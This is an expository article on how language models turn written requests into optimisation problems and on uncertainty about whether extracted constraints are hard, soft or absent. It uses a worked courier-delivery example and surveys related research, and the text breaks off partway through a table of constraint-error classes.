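# Uncertain constraints in optimisation problems extracted by language models

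## From a written request to a problem a solver can handle

Mathematical optimisation is the search for the best decision among those that satisfy certain conditions. Courier firms use it to plan routes, and hospitals use it to draw up rosters. Until recently, a specialist had to turn each task into equations before a computer could solve it. A large language model can now do much of this work from an ordinary written request, which researchers call *autoformulation*. But it is often unclear from the request whether something is required, merely preferred, or not intended as a requirement at all. The model still has to produce a specific problem, and the solver will solve that problem as written.

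Suppose that a courier firm sends such a system this message:

> Plan tomorrow's 40 deliveries as cheaply as possible. Drivers work eight hours. The pharmacies should get theirs by noon. Vans come back to the depot.

A dispatcher with a year at the firm would know what to do with each sentence, but a language model has only the words and what it has learned about courier firms in general.

### The parts of an optimisation problem

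The quantities open to decision are the *variables*. For the courier firm they record which van carries each parcel, the order of the stops and the arrival time at each. The *objective* is the quantity the solver minimises or maximises, here the total cost. *Constraints* are conditions on the variables, and *parameters* are the known numbers that enter the objective and the constraints, such as driving times and wages. Xiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Operations Research*, a survey of nearly 180 publications, give the general form:

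minimise f(x)
subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m, and hⱼ(x) = 0 for j = 1, …, p

Here x stands for all the variables together, f is the objective, and each g or h is one constraint. The last three sentences of the courier's message could become three such lines:

- **H**: finishing time − starting time ≤ 8 hours, for every driver
- **N**: arrival time ≤ 12:00, for every pharmacy
- **R**: last stop = depot, for every van

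The problem must also require each of the 40 parcels to reach its address exactly once, which the firm never stated. Without this constraint, the cheapest plan is to send out no vans.

A *hard constraint* is a condition that every acceptable solution must meet, even if meeting it worsens the objective. A solution that meets all the hard constraints is *feasible*, and the set of all feasible solutions is the *feasible set*. If this set is empty, the problem is infeasible and the solver can only report this. Otherwise, the solver looks for the feasible solution with the best objective value.

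A constraint is *active* if it limits the optimum, and inactive if the best plan would have met it anyway. Textbooks often call active constraints "binding", but here a requirement is *binding* if the user really holds it as a hard constraint. A requirement can be binding without being active. For example, if the cheapest plan has every driver home by three o'clock, the eight-hour limit on the working day is not active, though the firm may well regard it as binding.

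### How autoformulation works

*OptiMUS-0.3* (AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey finding that 81% of users of Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, hold advanced degrees. IJCAI's *LLMs for Constraint Modeling* (2026), a tutorial at a large AI conference, describes the step from a real problem to variables, constraints and objectives as a widely recognised bottleneck. Autoformulation is an attempt to make this step easier.

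OptiMUS-0.3 follows the usual sequence. The language model first picks out the parameters and describes the objective and each constraint in plain language. It then turns these descriptions into mathematics, defining the variables as it does so, and writes Python code for the objective and each constraint. The system joins the pieces of code into one program and runs it with Gurobi. If the program crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times. The output is a plan and its objective value.

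Between steps the system keeps a record of the parameters, the clauses, the variables and a short note on the background of the problem. For the courier firm, "Vans come back to the depot" could be recorded as a clause or in the background note, and the solver would enforce it only if it were a clause. The record has no field for how firmly the user holds a constraint. The closest feature is a confidence score. The model rates its own output from 1 to 5, and if the rating is below 4, the system can ask the user or a stronger model for help. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues switched this feature off by default in their experiments. They also say that a written description very rarely has one unambiguous formulation, and that specialists normally reach the right one through several rounds with the user.

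Error messages do little to reveal this kind of ambiguity. If the firm does not care where its vans spend the night but the model has written R as a hard constraint, the code still runs and the solver finds the optimum, but the plan costs the firm more than necessary. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) calls such cases silent formulation failures, because the program runs cleanly while encoding the wrong problem. A solver's proof that a plan is optimal covers only the equations it was given.

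### From NL4Opt to current systems

This line of work begins with a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022. *NL4Opt Competition* (Ramamonjison, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes its 1,101 short word problems, all linear programs (problems whose objective and constraints are linear functions of the variables). Competitors first labelled the relevant phrases in a text and then, in a separate task, produced the formulation. The labels covered the variables, the parameters, the name and direction of the objective, and the direction and limit of each constraint. They could therefore mark eight hours as a maximum but not show whether that maximum was compulsory, a question that hardly came up in word problems of this type.

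The best team scored 0.899 on the formulation task. After the competition, the organisers gave the combined task to gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, and it scored 0.927 without training on the problems. General-purpose models soon became the main approach. The first version of OptiMUS set the pattern of formulating, coding, running and repairing, and Chain-of-Experts divided the work among several specialised agents. Other groups trained smaller models for the purpose, such as ORLM, which learned from synthetic examples, and SIRL, which was trained using the solver's results as a reward signal.

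By 2026 much of the research concerned the procedure around the model. In *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) let a single model write solver code, run it and revise it after seeing the result, with no further training. On nine benchmarks with 2,634 problems, this loop raised the average accuracy of one mid-sized open model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 46.5% to 65.2%. Accuracy reached 67.5% in a second version, where the model also keeps an editable record of sets, parameters, variables, objective and constraints. Luo and colleagues use this record to keep the formulation and the code consistent, but it would also be a natural place to note that a constraint is doubtful.

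Benchmark scoring gives developers little reason to do more. A typical benchmark compares the system's optimal value for each problem with a single stored answer, which works only if the text has one correct reading. The older benchmarks also consist almost entirely of hard constraints, as Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw (2026) point out in *ASTOR*. Their benchmark, SoftOR, contains 355 travel, staffing and selection problems that mix requirements with preferences. It tests whether a system can distinguish the two, but its answer key still classes each condition as definitely one or the other.

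### Hard, soft or absent

A requirement that a language model extracts from a request is at first only a *candidate constraint*. For example, if the noon deadline is treated as a hard constraint, "arrival time ≤ 12:00" goes into the problem unchanged and rules out every plan that reaches a pharmacy after noon.

A *soft constraint* is a condition that the user allows to be violated, either with a penalty or because other conditions have higher priority. Goel and colleagues describe it with a violation function v(x), which is zero when the condition holds and grows with the size of the violation. For the pharmacies, v(x) could be the total number of minutes by which deliveries arrive after noon. The deadline then moves from the constraints to the objective, for instance as an extra term w·v(x), where the weight w is the penalty for each minute of delay. The solver can then choose a late delivery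 if it saves enough elsewhere.

The remaining possibility is that the constraint is absent, meaning that the user does not require it. The model may have mistaken a sentence that describes the firm's habits or explains another part of the message for a requirement. It can also write a constraint that has no basis in the text. Ramamonjison and colleagues list both missing and extraneous constraints among the common errors of gpt-3.5-turbo.

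### Doubt about status, number and scope

Which of these readings is right is a question about the *status* of a requirement. Requests leave other things open as well, and it helps to keep them apart. Most requirements have the shape

a(k) ≤ b for every k in K

where a(k) might be the working time of driver k. The limit b is the number, and the group K is the scope. Status is the question of whether the line belongs among the constraints, in the objective or nowhere.

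If the firm had written "drivers work about eight hours", the number would be in doubt. A limit of eight and a quarter hours might change the plan slightly or not at all. This kind of doubt has its own research literature. *NLData2Opt* (Liu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) separates the problem text from the data tables, so a model has to find the relevant figures, calculate some from others and forecast some from past observations. Even the strongest models averaged no more than 0.77 out of 1 on any of the tasks. In all of them, however, it is clear from the text which constraints exist.

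Doubt about scope is doubt about whom or what a rule covers. "Drivers work eight hours" may apply to all drivers or only to new ones, and "vans come back to the depot" may or may not include a van hired for the day. A language model can assign a high probability to a rule being compulsory and still apply it to the wrong drivers or vans.

The distinctions blur at the extremes, since a limit of twenty-four hours a day or a rule that applies to nobody has no effect. In practice, the number, scope and status of a requirement depend on different evidence. A payroll record can supply the number and a staff list the scope, while the status usually depends on what the user would do if the requirement were not met. The checklist in NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, an appendix to the agency's handbook for systems engineers, has separate questions for status and number, the two that people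 confuse most easily. The engineer checks whether a requirement is needed by asking what the worst outcome would be without it, and checks the number by asking what the worst outcome would be if the tolerance doubled or tripled.

### Why the wording often leaves the status open

Engineers can tell a statement's status from its verb because they have agreed in advance on what the verbs mean. At NASA, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" marks a goal, and "will" introduces a fact or a declaration of purpose. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, defines both "must" and "shall" as absolute requirements in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*. It reserves "should" for items that someone may have valid reasons to ignore. Even these conventions differ in detail. LSU's *Writing Requirements* (2026), a set of course slides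 from Louisiana State University, follows NASA's scheme and tells students not to use "must".

People who write to a courier planner have not agreed on what words like "must" and "should" mean. "The flowers must be there before lunch" can express a contractual deadline or just eagerness. "Should" covers at least as wide a range, because it is also the polite way to give an order. A manager who writes that the pharmacies should get their deliveries by noon may be stating a hope or reminding a subordinate of a delivery contract. "Vans come back to the depot" contains no word of obligation. It could be a rule so familiar that nobody at the firm thinks of stating it as one, or a description of what normally happens.

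To build their benchmark, Goel and colleagues had to decide how strong a constraint such words express. For the travel problems, "must" and "need" signal a hard constraint, "should" and "plan to" a strong preference, and "prefer" and "would like" a weak one. The scheme is reasonable, but it shows how much has to be stipulated. "Plan to" marks a preference while "do not plan" marks a hard constraint, so a solver may put a traveller who plans to take the train on a plane, but not one who does not plan to fly. Any expression the rules do not cover counts as a weak preference and is flagged for human review. In another part of the benchmark, the phrase "the one thing we will not trade" marks the most important of several wishes, which is a soft constraint in the answer key. The language model made it a hard constraint, as a careful human reader might have done.

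The travel rules would give odd results for the courier's message. They would treat the noon deadline as a strong preference because it is worded with "should", and the eight-hour day as a weak one because it has no cue word. Anyone who knows that laws and contracts commonly limit drivers' hours would reverse that order. Goel and colleagues use similar background knowledge when they count a traveller's budget and destination as hard constraints regardless of wording. Since neither the verb nor the background knowledge is conclusive, a model can justifiably assign only a probability that many requirements are hard.

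### The courier example in numbers

Suppose the probabilities for the courier's message are as follows. The last column gives the damage if the firm carries out a plan that breaks the requirement and the requirement turns out to be binding.

| Candidate constraint | Wording in the message | Probability of being binding | Cost of breaking it if binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| H (eight-hour day) | "Drivers work eight hours." | 0.95 | 5,000 |
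| N (noon) | "The pharmacies should get theirs by noon." | 0.30 | 1,000 |
| R (return) | "Vans come back to the depot." | 0.60 | 500 |

Breaking a hard constraint can be given a price, even though the firm would reject any plan that breaks one if asked beforehand. The price represents the damage done when nobody asks and the breach is discovered on the day, such as when a driver is stranded at the end of a legal shift or a pharmacy cancels its contract.

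The probabilities are independent, so learning that the firm insists on noon does not change the probability that it insists on the return to the depot. Breaking a requirement that is not binding carries no penalty. This simplification treats a soft requirement like an absent one and ignores the firm's mild annoyance when it is not met.

Five plans are available:

| Plan | Candidate constraints it breaks | Cost of the plan |
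|---|---|---|
| A | none, but it needs a hired van | 1,600 |
| B | N | 1,000 |
| C | R | 900 |
| D | H | 950 |
| E | N and R | 800 |

All the figures are invented for illustration and are in the same currency. Plans B to E use only the firm's own vans, and no plan limited to those vans can meet all three candidate constraints.

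## How an uncertain constraint differs from an uncertain objective

If a language model is unsure about the objective, it can usually give the solver an average of the possible objectives. The resulting plan may not be the best one, but the user can still carry it out. Averaging fails for constraints because a plan that meets the averaged constraint may violate the real one, and a mistaken constraint may leave the solver with no plan. Inventing a constraint also does different damage from missing one. A serious objection to these claims is that any objective can be rewritten as a constraint and any constraint as part of the objective.

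### Averaging

Suppose that a haulier can fill a lorry with sand or gravel. Sand earns 9 per tonne. Gravel earns either 8 or 12 per tonne, with equal probability. If x is the number of tonnes of gravel and c the profit per tonne, the expected profit is

E[c·x] = E[c]·x = 10x

A solver that uses the average of 10 therefore picks gravel, which maximises expected profit. In half of all cases gravel earns only 8 per tonne, 1 less than sand would have earned, but the load is still legal and profitable.

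Now suppose that gravel certainly earns 10 per tonne, but the lorry's weight limit is either 8 or 12 tonnes, again with equal probability. If the solver uses the average limit, it loads 10 tonnes, which has a 50% chance of being illegal. Every load above 8 tonnes and up to 12 has that same chance. If all overloads are equally unacceptable, 10 tonnes is therefore never the right load, because a haulier who accepts the risk would earn more by loading 12 tonnes, and one who does not should load 8.

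The calculation for profit works because profit is proportional to c, but it can fail for other objectives. Suppose a delivery round takes seven or nine hours with equal probability, and overtime starts after eight. The average duration is eight hours, which would mean no overtime, but the firm pays for an hour of it on about half of its days. The solver can instead calculate the cost of a plan in each case and minimise the weighted mean. This is still an ordinary objective, at least for a firm that cares about its average costs and not especially about its worst days. A constraint can't be averaged in this way, because a plan is either allowed or forbidden, with no intermediate status to serve as the mean.

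Averaging also fails when the doubt is about whether a constraint is binding. In the courier example, the noon deadline for pharmacies (N) has a 0.30 probability of being binding. If drivers otherwise deliver until 6 p.m., the weighted average of the two deadlines is 0.30 × 12 + 0.70 × 18 = 16.2, or 4:12 p.m. This is too late if the firm requires delivery by noon, and restricts drivers for no benefit if it doesn't.

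### Regret and violation

*Regret* measures how much worse a chosen plan is than the best plan for the problem the user really had. If the constraints are right and only the objective is wrong, every plan the solver can return is feasible, and the regret stays in proportion to the error. Let f(x) be the true cost of plan x and f̂(x) the estimated cost, and suppose that the two never differ by more than δ. If x̂ is the plan with the lowest estimated cost and x* the plan with the lowest true cost, then

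f(x̂) ≤ f̂(x̂) + δ ≤ f̂(x*) + δ ≤ f(x*) + 2δ

The middle step holds because x̂ has the lowest estimated cost. The regret is at most twice the largest error, so small errors in the costs lead to small losses.

Constraints come with no such guarantee. The best plan often lies exactly on a limit, because going past it would improve the objective further. If the language model has set that limit even slightly too high, the plan breaks the true one. The risk grows quickly with the number of such limits. If a plan lies on five estimated limits, each independently as likely to be too high as too low, it has only about a 3% chance of respecting all five true limits.

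Regret is not a sensible measure for infeasible plans. Suppose that the courier firm requires all three candidate constraints: the eight-hour day (H), the noon deadline (N) and the return to the depot (R). Only plan A, at 1,600, is then feasible. A model that omits R gives plan C, at 900, and its regret is 900 − 1,600 = −700, which wrongly ranks C above the best feasible plan. *PolyStepOR* (2026), a paper on training predictors for optimisation problems, accordingly uses ordinary regret only where the feasible set is fixed. Otherwise one has to count violations separately or add a penalty for them.

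The solver may also find no plan. Only Plan A meets all three candidate constraints, and it needs a hired van. On a day when no van is available, a model that treats all three constraints as hard has no solution, even if the firm cares about only one of them. A mistake about fuel prices or wages cannot rule out every plan.

### Inventing a constraint and missing one

Let S be the set of plans the firm would accept. An invented constraint removes plans from S. Any plan the solver then finds is still acceptable, though it may cost more than necessary, and the solver fails only if no plan is left. A missed constraint lets the solver also choose plans outside S. If the objective is correct and the cheapest plan in this larger set lies in S, it is also the best plan in S, and the mistake does no harm. If the cheapest plan lies outside S, it is unacceptable because it breaks the missed constraint.

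Suppose that only the eight-hour day is binding for the courier firm. The best plan is then E, which costs 800. Inventing the noon deadline leads to plan C, which costs an extra 100, and inventing the return to the depot leads to plan B, which costs an extra 200. Inventing both leads to plan A, which costs an extra 800, far more than the 300 that the two errors add separately.

The harm from missing a constraint depends on what else the model has written down. If the model misses only the eight-hour day, no harm follows in this case, because plan E respects it anyway. But if the model also invents the other two constraints, the cheapest remaining plan is D, at 950. Plan D delivers the pharmacies' parcels before noon and returns the vans to the depot, as the invented constraints require, but it breaks the eight-hour day, the one rule the firm cares about, which does damage of 5,000.

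Invented constraints can do more damage than a missed one. Here, inventing two constraints adds 800 to the cost, while breaking a binding return rule would do damage of 500. But invented constraints are easier to find. A dispatcher can test a suspected one by deleting its line, solving the problem again and seeing how much the cost falls, whereas a missed constraint can't be tested this way because it has no line to delete.

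### Can each be rewritten as the other?

A mathematician may object that all this depends on notation. Any problem of the form "minimise f(x) over the plans x in S" has the same solutions as

minimise t
subject to f(x) ≤ t, with x in S

This is the *epigraph form*, after the mathematical term for the set of points on or above a function's graph. For any plan x, the smallest permitted t is f(x), so the smallest t overall is the lowest cost of any plan in S. The objective is now just t, and all uncertainty about costs is now in a constraint.

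Conversely, we can just as easily move a constraint g(x) ≤ 0 into the objective by adding a penalty I(x) that is zero if the plan x meets the constraint and infinite if it does not. Minimising f(x) + I(x) gives the same plans as the original problem, provided that at least one feasible plan has a finite cost. Any uncertainty about the constraint then becomes uncertainty about the objective.

Both conversions are correct, but the two kinds of doubt still behave differently. In the epigraph form, the solver chooses t and can raise it as far as necessary. If plan A might cost 1,500 or 1,700, t = 1,700 satisfies "cost ≤ t" in both cases. A large enough t exists for any finite list of possible costs, so doubt about the objective cannot by itself make a problem infeasible. In "arrival time ≤ 12:00", the right-hand side is fixed, so the solver has to change the plan instead, and there may be no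 plan that meets the deadline.

A budget removes this freedom. If the firm refuses to spend more than 1,600, "cost ≤ 1,600" is a hard constraint, and uncertainty about the price of the hired van may leave the firm without a plan. Whether an inequality contains a variable that can adjust to keep it true therefore matters more than whether it is about money.

The infinite penalty has a different weakness. Suppose that a candidate constraint has probability p of being binding. The expected penalty for breaking it is

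p × ∞ + (1 − p) × 0 = ∞ for every p > 0

The noon deadline (probability 0.30), the return to the depot (0.60) and the eight-hour day (0.95) all get the same infinite penalty, and only plan A has a finite expected cost. A far-fetched reading of the request with a probability of 1% would have as much force as a legal rule. In effect, every candidate constraint becomes binding regardless of its probability. If no plan meets every candidate, all plans have an infinite expected cost and the solver cannot rank them.

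Replacing infinity with a very large number M does not restore the equivalence. If it is certain that the firm insists on noon, any M above 600 makes plan A better than plan B, and the exact value is irrelevant. If the probability that it insists is 0.30, the solver compares 1,600 with 1,000 + 0.30M, and plan A is better only if M is above 2,000. At a probability of 0.01, the threshold is 60,000. The choice of plan now depends on the value of M, which has become an estimate of how much harm a late delivery would do.

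### When the distinction disappears

If the damage from a violation is finite and known, an uncertain constraint becomes an uncertain objective. For example, a late delivery to a pharmacy costs the courier firm 1,000 if the deadline is binding. Plan B delivers late and otherwise costs 1,000, so with a 30% chance that the deadline is binding, its expected cost is 1,000 + 0.30 × 1,000 = 1,300. The calculation would be the same if the firm had no deadline but faced a 30% chance of a 1,000 repair bill on that route. Soft-constraint relaxations rely on this equivalence. They require the user to put a price on the violation and be willing to trade it against other costs. Many firms could do this for a late parcel, but perhaps not for a driver's legal hours.

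Worst-case optimisation treats an uncertain objective and an uncertain constraint by the same rule, but with different consequences. It picks the plan that does best when everything uncertain turns out as badly as it can. If gravel earns 8 or 12 per tonne, the haulier plans with 8, and if the weight limit is 8 or 12 tonnes, the haulier loads 8. Neither decision uses probabilities. Adding possible costs can at most raise the worst-case cost, while adding possible constraints can rule out every plan.

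### Inferring constraints from behaviour

Researchers who teach machines by demonstration must decide whether an expert's behaviour reveals a preference or a rule. The older approach, *inverse reinforcement learning*, infers a reward function, which scores situations and actions in a way that would explain what the expert did. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) instead assume the reward is known, for example "reach the goal by a short route", and infer which places, actions or features are off limits.

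They assume that the expert usually, though not always, picks a route with a high reward. For a set of constraints C, a permitted route ξ with reward R(ξ) has the probability

P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z(C)

where Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all permitted routes. Forbidden routes have probability zero. Adding a constraint removes terms from Z(C) and so makes the remaining routes more probable. The best candidate is the one that removes the most probable routes without removing any that the expert took. In other words, if a tempting short cut exists and nobody uses it, something probably forbids it. The algorithm adds one constraint at a time and stops when the next one would barely improve the fit.

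In a test on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, every constraint the algorithm found was real, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because hardly any traveller to the opposite bottom corner would have wanted to make that move. A constraint that applies but is inactive has almost no effect on behaviour. The stopping threshold also sets the balance between inventing constraints and missing them. With fewer than ten demonstrations, a low threshold gave a close match to the observed routes but produced many false constraints. When 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor, the algorithm detected the obstacle but marked only some of the squares it covered and added three false ones. Scobee and Sastry point out that a lower threshold might have found the missing squares along with more false ones.

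A courier planner could use the firm's past routes in the same way. If the vans have always returned to the depot, even when leaving them elsewhere would have been cheaper, R is probably binding. If returning was always the cheapest option, the records don't show whether R is binding. The method also needs demonstrations with no violations, so one van left at a driver's house overnight would exclude R, however strict the firm normally is.

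In principle, a reward-learning system could explain the same behaviour with a penalty. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of why the difference matters. The shortest path to a goal earns 10 and passes through a certain place, while the second-shortest earns 9 and avoids it. The expert always takes the second path. A learner can infer that the place is forbidden, or that passing through it carries a penalty of, say, 1.5, which would reduce the shortest path's reward to 8.5. Either would explain the expert's choice. Now suppose that the second path earns only 8 in a new environment. A learner that inferred a constraint still avoids the place, but one that inferred a penalty goes through it, because 8.5 is more than 8.

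The example counts against the objection about notation, at least for systems that reuse what they have learned. A penalty that has the same effect as a rule at today's prices may stop doing so when prices change, and a courier firm plans new routes every day. The example does not prove that inferring a constraint is correct, because an expert who merely disliked the place would have behaved identically in the first environment. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, which is why researchers in this field usually assume that the reward is known. Even then, several sets of constraints may fit, and many methods select the smallest.

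Bayesian methods also represent uncertainty about the constraints. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024), each feature of the environment has a binary variable c, indicating whether it is a constraint, and a separate penalty weight w. The algorithm repeatedly flips one binary variable or adjusts one weight, then checks how well the result explains a person's ranking of demonstrations into groups such as good, bad and very bad. The variable c and the weight w correspond to the two columns of the courier table, the probability that a constraint is binding and the penalty for violating it.

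The separation is imperfect because only the product of c and w enters the reward. A constraint with a weight of zero has the same effect as no constraint, so a ranking alone is not enough to distinguish them. Papadimitriou and Brown also treat all constraints as soft, with finite penalties, which largely removes the difference between constraints and objectives.

### Predicting numbers that appear in constraints

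Predict+Optimize, a separate line of research, deals with problems in which some numbers are unknown when the solver runs and a trained model has to predict them. Researchers train the model to reduce the regret of the resulting plan instead of the prediction error. Earlier researchers allowed unknown numbers only in the objective because, as Hu, Lee and Lee (2022) explain in *Predict+Optimize for Packing and Covering LPs with Unknown Parameters in Constraints*, unknown numbers in the constraints might make the plan infeasible.

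Their solution is to let the user correct the plan once the true numbers are known. For example, a shop that has ordered more than its storeroom can hold throws the excess away and bears the cost. A plan's *post-hoc regret* is then

f(corrected plan) − f(best plan) + penalty for the correction

where f is the cost under the true numbers. As *Branch & Learn with Post-hoc Correction for Predict+Optimize* (2023) notes, this reduces to ordinary regret if the unknown numbers are only in the objective. The correction and its penalty are there because of the constraints.

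One of the experiments shows how much the predictions depend on the penalty. The task was to send as much traffic as possible through three real networks whose links had unknown capacities. The new method's post-hoc regret was 10 to 11% lower than that of the best conventional method, but its predicted capacities were several orders of magnitude too high. Hu and colleagues had set the penalty to zero because they cared only about which paths to use, so a plan that exceeded the capacities could be scaled down without penalty. When violations aren't penalised, training doesn't push the model to predict the limit correctly.

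In another experiment, a factory had to order ore of unknown metal content and pay a surcharge for late additional orders. For brass, the mean squared error of the predictions was 396 without a surcharge and 37 with a surcharge of half the normal price. The second error is about as low as that of the best conventional methods.

The next version, *Two-Stage Predict+Optimize for Mixed Integer Linear Programs with Unknown Parameters in Constraints* (Hu, Lee and Lee, 2023), replaces the fixed correction rule with a second optimisation. The solver first finds a plan x₁ with the predicted numbers. Once the true numbers θ are known, it solves

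minimise f(x, θ) + penalty for changing x₁ to x
subject to the true constraints

This lowered the post-hoc regret in the brass problem by 6 to 36% compared with the earlier framework. The benefit of training with corrections in mind grew as the penalty for corrections increased. In a problem with 15 nurses and an unknown number of patients, the method's advantage over the best conventional predictor rose from about 8% at the lowest penalty to 62% at the highest.

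For plans that cannot be changed afterwards, Hu and colleagues suggest an infinite or very large penalty for any change, which trains the model to predict cautiously. They tested this on a knapsack problem, where the solver chooses items of unknown size for a container of fixed capacity. The share of plans that were feasible under the true sizes was 0% at a penalty factor of 0.25, 51% at 1, 52% at 2 and 99% at 4. A larger penalty makes plans more reliable, but anyone who needs a particular level of reliability would have to find the right factor by trial and error.

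Corrective action plus a penalty is still current practice, and *PolyStepOR* uses it. The courier firm could adapt it, because a dispatcher who sees the plan before the vans leave can object, and the firm can then hire another van at short notice. But whether a requirement is binding is harder to learn than a number. Hu and colleagues have past cases with the true capacity or metal content recorded, whereas few firms record which sentences in their old requests were binding. If nobody complained about a breach, that is only weak evidence that the requirement was not binding.

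### YUKTI and its robustness score

*YUKTI* (Mishra, 2026), a single-author preprint whose results are all self-reported, brings uncertainty into autoformulation itself. Mishra criticises earlier systems for giving the solver a single guess for each number. In YUKTI, every relationship in the problem has a probability distribution over its coefficients and a label that marks it as given, assumed or taken from a benchmark. The system finds a pool of plans and then draws new coefficients many times. Each plan's robustness score ρ is the share of draws in which the plan is feasible and no other feasible plan beats it. With several objectives, one plan beats another if it is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one.

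Using an average in a constraint can hide a high risk of violating it. In one of the preprint's examples, the second stage of a simulated health-screening plan required a quantity to be at least 0.55. The first stage passed on a single estimate of 0.58, which appeared to satisfy this requirement. When Mishra passed on the whole distribution instead, the probability of falling below the minimum was 60%.

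The score ρ loses some of this information because it combines whether a plan is feasible with whether it is the best. The courier example shows what can go wrong if we draw the status of each requirement at random, with the probabilities given earlier. There is only one objective, so a feasible plan is unbeaten if it is the cheapest.

| Plan | Cost | Feasible | Feasible and cheapest (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
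| A | 1,600 | 100% | 17% |
| B | 1,000 | 70% | 40% |
| C | 900 | 40% | 12% |
| D | 950 | 5% | 3% |
| E | 800 | 28% | 28% |

Plan E scores higher than plan A, although it breaks a binding requirement 72% of the time and plan A never does. Plan A loses points whenever something cheaper would also have worked, and plan E loses points when it fails a pharmacy or the depot, but the score does not distinguish between these failures. YUKTI's selection rule discards the plans whose ρ is below the median and picks the remaining plan closest to the ideal value of the objectives. Among these five plans, it would choose E. Reporting the two percentages separately would avoid the problem without extra computation.

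The preprint also contains a theorem about regret. It gives each plan a value between zero and some maximum, and an infeasible plan gets zero. Here ρ stands for the probability that a plan has the highest value in the pool, which is a different quantity from the score above, since several plans can be unbeaten at once when there are several objectives. The theorem states that

expected regret = (1 − ρ) × average shortfall when the plan is not the best

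This is true because a plan has no regret when it is the best. But giving infeasible plans a value of zero limits how much harm from a violation the theorem can count. Suppose the courier firm earns 2,000 from the day's deliveries. If plan D breaks a binding eight-hour limit, the firm's profit is 2,000 − 950 − 5,000 = −3,950, but the theorem treats it as zero, as if the firm had broken even. If every plan in the pool is infeasible in a draw, they all have a value of zero and tie for the best. Each plan then has zero regret, so the draw even counts in favour of ρ.

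Mishra's empirical results mostly concern uncertain objectives. In a simulation where the true effects of several measures differed from the assumed ones, YUKTI's choice had a mean regret of 0.021, compared with 1.091 for a plan based on single estimates. The gain was much smaller on a public dataset of 41,188 telemarketing contacts, where the conversion rate was 15.2% with the cautious rule and 14.6% with the rule based on single estimates. Neither test involved any doubt about which constraints applied. In a third test, on pharmaceutical marketing, constraints including patient-style consent rules for contacting doctors and a cap on email frequency left only 312 of 1,296 possible actions, but Mishra wrote them in as fixed rules.

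YUKTI's distributions describe doubt about numbers and about the shape of relationships. They can move a deadline from half past eleven to half past twelve, but every draw includes a deadline. To represent doubt about whether "The pharmacies should get theirs by noon" is a constraint at all, the system would also need draws without it. That would be a modest change to the software, which can already replace one formula with another at random. Finding a trustworthy probability for each constraint would be harder, and the language model that read the request would have to supply it.

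## How often language models misread requirements, and whether they know it

When language models extract constraints, they leave out some that belong in the problem and add others that don't. Researchers have counted both kinds of mistake, but they have only begun to measure how often a model confuses a requirement with a preference. The main benchmark for this confusion records the model's verdicts but not its confidence.

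### Missing and superfluous constraints

Refai and Ahmed (2025), in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, compare the constraints in a generated formulation with those in a reference formulation. Let TP be the number of constraints that appear in both, FP the number that appear only in the generated one, and FN the number that appear only in the reference. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)
recall = TP / (TP + FN)

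Low precision means the model has added constraints that are not required, and low recall means it has missed some that are. Suppose the courier firm requires the eight-hour day (H) and the return to the depot (R), but the model writes down H and the noon deadline (N). H is correct, N is not required and R is missing, so precision and recall are both 1/2.

Refai and Ahmed gave four standard problems to GPT-5 and two small open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and DeepSeek Math 7B. They worded the instructions in six ways, which produced 72 formulations. The hardest problem was to schedule aircraft landings with a minimum gap between each pair of aircraft. Of its 18 formulations, 12 lacked at least one constraint, and only 2 contained one that didn't belong. The models generally got the landing windows right but had trouble with the gaps. In the easiest problem, choosing items for a knapsack, no formulation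 lacked a constraint, but LLaMA added redundant ones under four of the six instructions. Across all four problems, 23 formulations had something missing and about 15 had something unnecessary.

Some of these errors are minor. LLaMA lost precision on the knapsack problem for stating that quantities can't be negative, which is redundant when each item is either packed or left behind. DeepSeek lost recall on a diet problem for omitting the same constraint, although its optimal cost was still correct. Precision and recall weight every constraint equally, so omitting this bound counts as much as omitting the required gap between two aircraft.

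A model can also reach the correct optimal value despite serious omissions. Under one of the six instructions, GPT-5 recovered only 40% of the constraints in the diet problem but still got the right cost, presumably because the missing constraints were inactive with the figures given. They might be active if food prices were different.

Refai and Ahmed conclude that good solutions depend mainly on high recall and on getting the numbers in the constraints right. They report a correlation of 0.92 between numerical error in the constraints and distance from the true optimum, and a much weaker one of −0.39 between recall and that distance. A single LLaMA formulation probably accounts for much of the 0.92 correlation, because its objective value was off by a factor of 160, while no other reported error exceeded 100%. On the landing problem, DeepSeek twice had full recall and no numerical error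 in its constraints, yet missed the optimum by 75% and 92% because it left out most of the variables.

A larger set of results also suggests that omissions are the more common error. Goel and colleagues tested five solver-based systems on 435 standard problems with only hard constraints. A system that reports a lower cost than the reference answer has probably missed a constraint, which let the solver choose a plan that should have been ruled out, while one that reports a higher cost has probably added a constraint. Across the five systems, 242 answers had costs below the reference and 108 had costs above it. These counts measure missed and added constraints only indirectly, because a mistake in the objective can shift the cost either way and a mistake in an inactive constraint doesn't shift it at all.

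The wording of the instructions matters too. Refai and Ahmed gave LLaMA the same description of a problem about assigning aircraft to routes, but varied the instructions. LLaMA recovered every constraint when they simply asked it to identify the parts of the problem and write them down, but its recall fell to 0.33 when they asked it to draft three formulations and pick the best. GPT-5 had full precision and recall on this problem under all six instructions.

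### Nine classes of constraint error

Precision and recall don't show what kind of mistake a model has made. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, therefore sort errors by type. Their scheme has 31 types of constraint error in nine classes, to which the courier firm's problem can supply examples:

| Class of error | Possible example in the courier problem |
|---|---|
| Mistranslated rule | The noon deadline limits when vans leave, not when parcels arrive. |
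| Missing basic structure | Nothing requires the parcels to reach their addresses. |
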